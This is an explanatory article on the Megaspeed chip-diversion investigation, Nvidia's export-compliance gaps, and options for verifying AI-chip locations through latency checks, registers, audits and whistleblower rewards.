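Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's AI chips. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether some of them went to China, according to *WRAPUP 8-Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls* (2026), a Reuters report. The allegation remains unproven, and Jensen Huang says he doesn't believe it. In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates to the Entity List over suspected diversion, according to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed* (2026).

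Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before that, but its own accounts of when don't agree.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer after a check that raised no red flags | Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel |
| Late 2024 | US authorities first asked for records on Megaspeed | Teter |
| May 2025 | BIS asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records | US government |
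| June 2025 | Nvidia banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed | Nvidia's spokesperson |
| October 2025 | Teter called for Nvidia to block Megaspeed | Teter |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million | Malaysian trade records |

*Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the late 2024 request. The June date comes from a company statement in Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, which stresses that the block was voluntary. At the time, BIS had neither put Megaspeed on the Entity List nor sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for it.

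Teter testified that he asked for the block in October, after Nvidia couldn't carry out a satisfactory inspection at one of Megaspeed's Malaysian sites. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), Huang told senators that Nvidia's staff had visited the data centres and found nothing to support the diversion claims. But he said some equipment was still in boxes, and Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the staff look inside.

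The November imports came after both dates. The figures in Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, come from a Bloomberg investigation. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers, and Teter said Nvidia hadn't automatically told all of them about the block, which may explain the imports. The shipments may also have been earlier orders already on their way.

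Nvidia's statements at the time are harder to explain. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that its checks had accounted for all of Megaspeed's chips, and that US officials it consulted had said it didn't have to stop supplying the company. But by either of Nvidia's dates, it had already stopped supplying Megaspeed. Teter has since testified that Nvidia didn't tell the government about the block.

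Huang and Teter also disagree about when Huang found out. Teter said he told Huang "right away", while Huang said he learned of it "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026).

The records Nvidia gave investigators had gaps too. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had undercounted the chips Megaspeed bought through server makers by 50,000. If those chips cost about $45,000 each, like the GB300s in the trade records, they would be worth more than $2 billion. Nvidia told Washington it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. When Bloomberg asked about those two, Nvidia declined to comment.

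### Nvidia's questions about the investigation

Nvidia sought information about the case from BIS while BIS was relying on it for evidence. In 2025, Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation of her, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Teter understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who referred him to the bureau's enforcement officials. They reportedly told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

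A company has good reason to ask whether a large customer is under investigation, since it may need to stop selling to that customer. But Teter's inquiry followed a meeting with the customer itself. Lawmakers asked him whether Huang had wanted this done as a favour to Alice Huang, and he said one "must consider the possibility". Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, said Teter hadn't known about the relationship when he intervened. According to the committee, the enforcement officials disclosed nothing, so this part of the system seems to have worked.

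### Who was in charge of compliance?

According to ABC News' *Nvidia general counsel faces questions from lawmakers about export controls* (2026), Huang repeatedly told lawmakers that Teter was responsible for export compliance. Teter said no single executive was responsible, and AsiaOne reports that the sales, finance, legal and shipping departments shared the work. Mast said Nvidia probably had the controls of a video game chip company.

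Teter also said Nvidia doesn't know where all its export-controlled chips are. It usually knows which companies buy from server makers such as Dell, but has much more trouble finding out who rents the chips from cloud companies. He told the committee that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling.

Nvidia says it has complied with export law. On 30 November 2026 it announced a new post, chief compliance officer, that will report to both the chief executive and the board. The board has also set up a committee to oversee export controls.

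The government didn't handle Megaspeed much better. It asked for records in late 2024 but took about two years to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Even by the later of its dates, Nvidia acted a year before BIS did. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration didn't share its concerns with Nvidia.

### How can a chip prove where it is?

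One way to depend less on a seller's records is to ask the chip. Location verification uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the result.
3. The landmark checks the signature against a list of genuine chips. Because the number was random, the chip can't have prepared its answer in advance.
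4. The landmark measures how long the answer took.

The time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

**greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × speed of light**

Light covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away:

4 ÷ 2 × 300 = 600

Kuala Lumpur is within that distance, but mainland China, about 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point, is not. The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and the chip needs time to respond.

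A slow answer shows much less about where a chip is. If the answer takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, as far as Shanghai, or it could be nearby on a congested network. Regulators would therefore need landmarks close to the data centres they want to check, especially near borders. Hanoi is only about 130 kilometres from China, so a landmark there could rule China out only if the chip answered in less than a millisecond.

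The method can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass every check. A chip that is switched off or disconnected gives no response, so an inspector has to find out why. The method also fails if someone copies the secret key out of the chip, because another device could then respond in its place.

### From "no backdoors" to Fleet Intelligence

In August 2025, when Congress was considering a bill to require location checks, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog against building "kill switches" or backdoors into chips. He said hackers and hostile governments would find them too. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device that the US government designed so that officials could decode messages. Researchers soon found flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional software that customers control,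 such as the feature that lets owners find a lost phone.

Reber's argument is strong against a switch that lets an outsider turn off a hospital's computers. It is weaker against location checks, which only require the chip to respond to a query, not to carry out a remote command. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to worry. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned it over alleged backdoors in the H20, and a US law requiring tracking would have made its denials harder to believe.

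Later in 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software for its customers. It is free, its code is public, and it monitors the health of the chips and uses cryptography to check for tampering, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses server data and communication delays to judge whether a chip is in an authorised place.

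The requirement that Nvidia announced in November 2026 applies to foreign "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. Customers may accept the requirement if it speeds up their licences. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the software "by all means" if it helped customers get approval.

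Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's main tracking tool, still covers few of its chips. Nvidia says the software monitors more than 100,000, but by October 2025 the company had shipped at least 2.5 million of the Blackwell generation alone. The government has most reason to track the generation that includes the H200, but Teter said the software isn't well suited to those chips.

### Who would hold the keys and the data?

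Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence, decided who must use it and could change that decision. A government that wanted an independent check could run the landmarks itself. Nvidia would still have to supply the list of genuine chips and their public keys, which reveal nothing about the secret keys. BIS could then check a chip's location without asking Nvidia.

A full record would be sensitive because it would show how much computing power each customer has and where. Foreign governments might not want Washington to have this information, and a rival could learn a lot from a leak. BIS could limit the risk by storing only whether each chip responded from its permitted country. An allied government could also run landmarks on its own territory and report only the failed checks to BIS.

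Some proposals go further and make the chip stop working without permission. Ansari describes one in which thousands of small blocks spread across a chip each count down a usage allowance, which only a valid licence can renew. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but whoever issued the licences could turn off much of the world's AI. If Nvidia held the key for signing licences, it would be more powerful than it is now. If BIS held it alone, few foreign customers would trust the chips. Requiring two signatures, for example from BIS and an allied government, would make abuse harder, but a delay by either one could shut down a data centre whose operator had broken no rules.

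Ansari thinks the hardware only needs to show visible traces of tampering, like the seals that international inspectors put on nuclear material. The hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break into. Someone would still have to go and look at the chips.

### Inspectors and a chip register

Inspectors don't have to count every chip. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 500 of them are missing. If an inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

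1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 50 chips are missing, the same inspection has a 26% chance of detecting the loss, and the inspector would need to check about 600 chips to get back to 95%. Detecting a small loss therefore requires checking far more chips than detecting a diversion large enough to matter for training a leading model.

Checking a sample of chips from a list works only if the inspector chooses which chips to check and the list is complete. An inspector using Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips could have found every chip it included and still not known about the other 50,000.

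A chip register could help a control work without relying on one firm. It would record each chip's serial number, owner and location, and owners would have to report every sale or move. The main problem is honest reporting rather than scale, since vehicle registers handle far larger numbers. BIS could check the reports by collecting the same facts from parties with different interests. Nvidia would report what it sold to server makers, the server makers would report their customers, and customs officers would report what crossed the border. Malaysian trade records revealed the November imports because neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed had written those records.

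BIS has few people to do this work. In 2025 it had a budget of $191 million and fewer than 600 staff to cover every controlled product, from chips to chemicals. Only one export control officer stationed abroad covered Southeast Asia and Australasia. Congress raised the budget to $235 million for 2026, about as much as Nvidia now takes in every four and a half hours. BIS also needs the host government's cooperation to visit a foreign site, and in China the commerce ministry has to arrange the visit.

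### Auditors and whistleblowers

Private auditors could add staff quickly, but an auditor chosen and paid by the seller or data centre has a reason to find nothing wrong. Boeing's employees faced a similar conflict of interest when they certified its aircraft on the government's behalf.

An experiment in India suggests a remedy. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat on audits of 473 industrial plants. Plants normally hired their own auditors. For a random half, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors rechecked some readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants cut their pollution. BIS could assign auditors to data centres this way and charge chipmakers to finance the fund. Checking again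 for missing chips is harder than remeasuring chimney smoke, so the rechecks would have to be quick and unannounced.

Whistleblowers can report what an inspection misses, such as an order to hide equipment before a visit. A bill that Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025 would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. In 2023 BIS fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling to Huawei. A reward at those rates would have been $30 million to $90 million, enough to tempt a well-paid manager at a server company. A warehouse worker in another country may worry more about arrest or losing a visa. BIS would also need staff to sort good tips from bad.

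Whistleblowers and customs records are the sources of evidence that depend least on Nvidia. Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026) reports that news organisations with far fewer resources than Nvidia had documented dangers among its customers that Nvidia said it hadn't found.

### Controls at several layers

Better checks help enforce a limit on chip sales, but not if Nvidia persuades the president to lift it. The United States and its allies can also control the supply chain at other points, where the companies involved have different interests.

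| Layer | What the control restricts | Companies with most to gain from loosening it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking tools | China's ability to make advanced chips | ASML, Tokyo Electron and US toolmakers |
| Foundries | Chips that TSMC and others make for Chinese designers | TSMC and Samsung |
| High-bandwidth memory | A part that Chinese AI chips need | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Finished chips | What China can buy | Nvidia and AMD |
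| Cloud access | What Chinese companies can rent | Cloud companies and Nvidia |

If Nvidia won looser limits on chip sales, ASML still couldn't ship its best machines to China. Nvidia even has a commercial reason to want the limits on tools and memory to stay, because they hold back Huawei. It has also accepted the November 2026 rule on rented chips, at least publicly, and says it supports a law that would give the rule a firmer legal basis. It made that statement three days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate, so its lobbying when it is under less pressure will be a better guide to its position.

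These layers aren't backups for each other, though. A Chinese developer can use chips that Chinese factories make, chips it imports or chips it rents abroad, so the total is the sum of the three:

**compute available = made at home + imported + rented**

Suppose controls limit China to 2 units of computing power from each of three sources, one of which is imports, for a total of 6. If the US government then lets imports rise to 8, the total doubles to 12, even though the other controls still work perfectly. The H200s that BIS approved, which far outnumbered Huawei's expected output, could have had a similar effect. Using several layers prevents one company from ending all the controls, but that company can still undo much of their effect.

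A second government's consent would be a true backup if it were required for the same chip. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, for example, so Taiwan could require its own licence before an advanced chip leaves for China. A US president who wanted the sale would need Taiwan to agree. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and is unlikely to block a sale that Washington wants. Allies have more influence when deciding whether to join a new restriction, as the Netherlands and Japan did with chipmaking tools.

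Singapore and Malaysia can do more on enforcement, because they have powers in their own territory that BIS lacks. Singapore detained Alice Huang during its investigation. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship US-made AI chips, so its customs officers can now stop a shipment for breaking Malaysian law. But both countries also want data centre investment, which gives them a reason not to investigate too closely.

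Cloud providers already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates monitoring through these records as feasible today. But a customer can split its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. The records would also come from another small group of powerful companies.

### Should governments keep the supply chain concentrated?

More competition might reduce Nvidia's influence, but Barnett (2026) gives a reason for caution in *The Closing Window*. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, examines what could make it impossible for governments to restrain AI later. Governments can track new chips today because very few factories make them. Tracking would become much harder if production spread to many more. Chips that have already left the factory are even harder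 to trace, and once they are widely scattered, that may be impossible to reverse.

Barnett rates AI companies' influence as a separate, reversible threat, but considers losing the ability to track chips difficult to reverse. On that view, a government should keep the concentrated supply chain and tolerate a powerful lobby for now, because it can curb the lobby's influence later.

Company influence and the loss of chip tracking are more closely connected than Barnett's table of how the threats affect one another suggests. The table shows no direct link from the first to the second, but Nvidia lobbied for H200 sales to China, and Teter knows of no checks on the chips there. A future president could end Nvidia's influence in a day but couldn't recover the chips already in China.

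The benefit of concentration also shrinks as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years at the slowest rate, or about three in two years at the fastest. Even if the supply chain stayed as concentrated as it is now, that would therefore help for only a limited and unknown time.

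### Would more chipmakers weaken the lobby?

The answer depends on where the new competitors are and what they make.

| Change in the market | Lobbying power | US leverage |
|---|---|---|
| More American chip designers that all use TSMC | Lower for each firm, unless they campaign together | Mostly unchanged |
| More advanced foundries in allied countries | Little change for Nvidia, less for TSMC | Shared among more governments |
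| A strong Chinese supplier | Stronger arguments for US firms that want to sell | Much lower |

Mancur Olson's theory explains the first row. Suppose that looser rules would bring the industry an extra profit of 10, and that a successful campaign costs 3. A firm with 80% of the market gains 8 and will pay for the campaign alone. If four equal firms share the market, each gains 2.5, so none will pay for it alone. They could still split the cost at 0.75 each, and a trade association makes that easy to arrange. Nvidia and AMD lobbied for the same changes to the chip bills in September 2026. Competition might therefore weaken the lobby less than Olson's theory suggests, although by lowering prices it would also shrink the profit at stake.

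Officials would probably gain more from having someone else to ask. When Nvidia says a condition is unworkable or a feature would take years to build, BIS has few others who can judge the claim. A rival that had already built the feature could show that Nvidia was wrong. A second source is less useful when all the companies want the same answer, as they do on whether to sell to China.

Enforcement would be slower with more sellers. After BIS issued its November 2026 rule, Nvidia reportedly blocked server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply (TechSpot, *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*, 2026). That one company's decision covered most of the supply to those countries. With ten large sellers, BIS would have to rely on all ten, and smugglers could buy from whichever was most careless.

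On balance, more American chip designers would be worth having, because they would weaken Nvidia's control over information without reducing US leverage much. Google and Amazon are already designing their own chips. The United States has much less reason to encourage advanced foundries or toolmakers that its own and its allies' laws can't reach.

Any requirement for secure metering or licensing features inside chips should come before the market spreads out much further. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop these features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began at the start of 2027, the features would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, governments would have to rely on software checks, inspectors and sales records for most chips in use.
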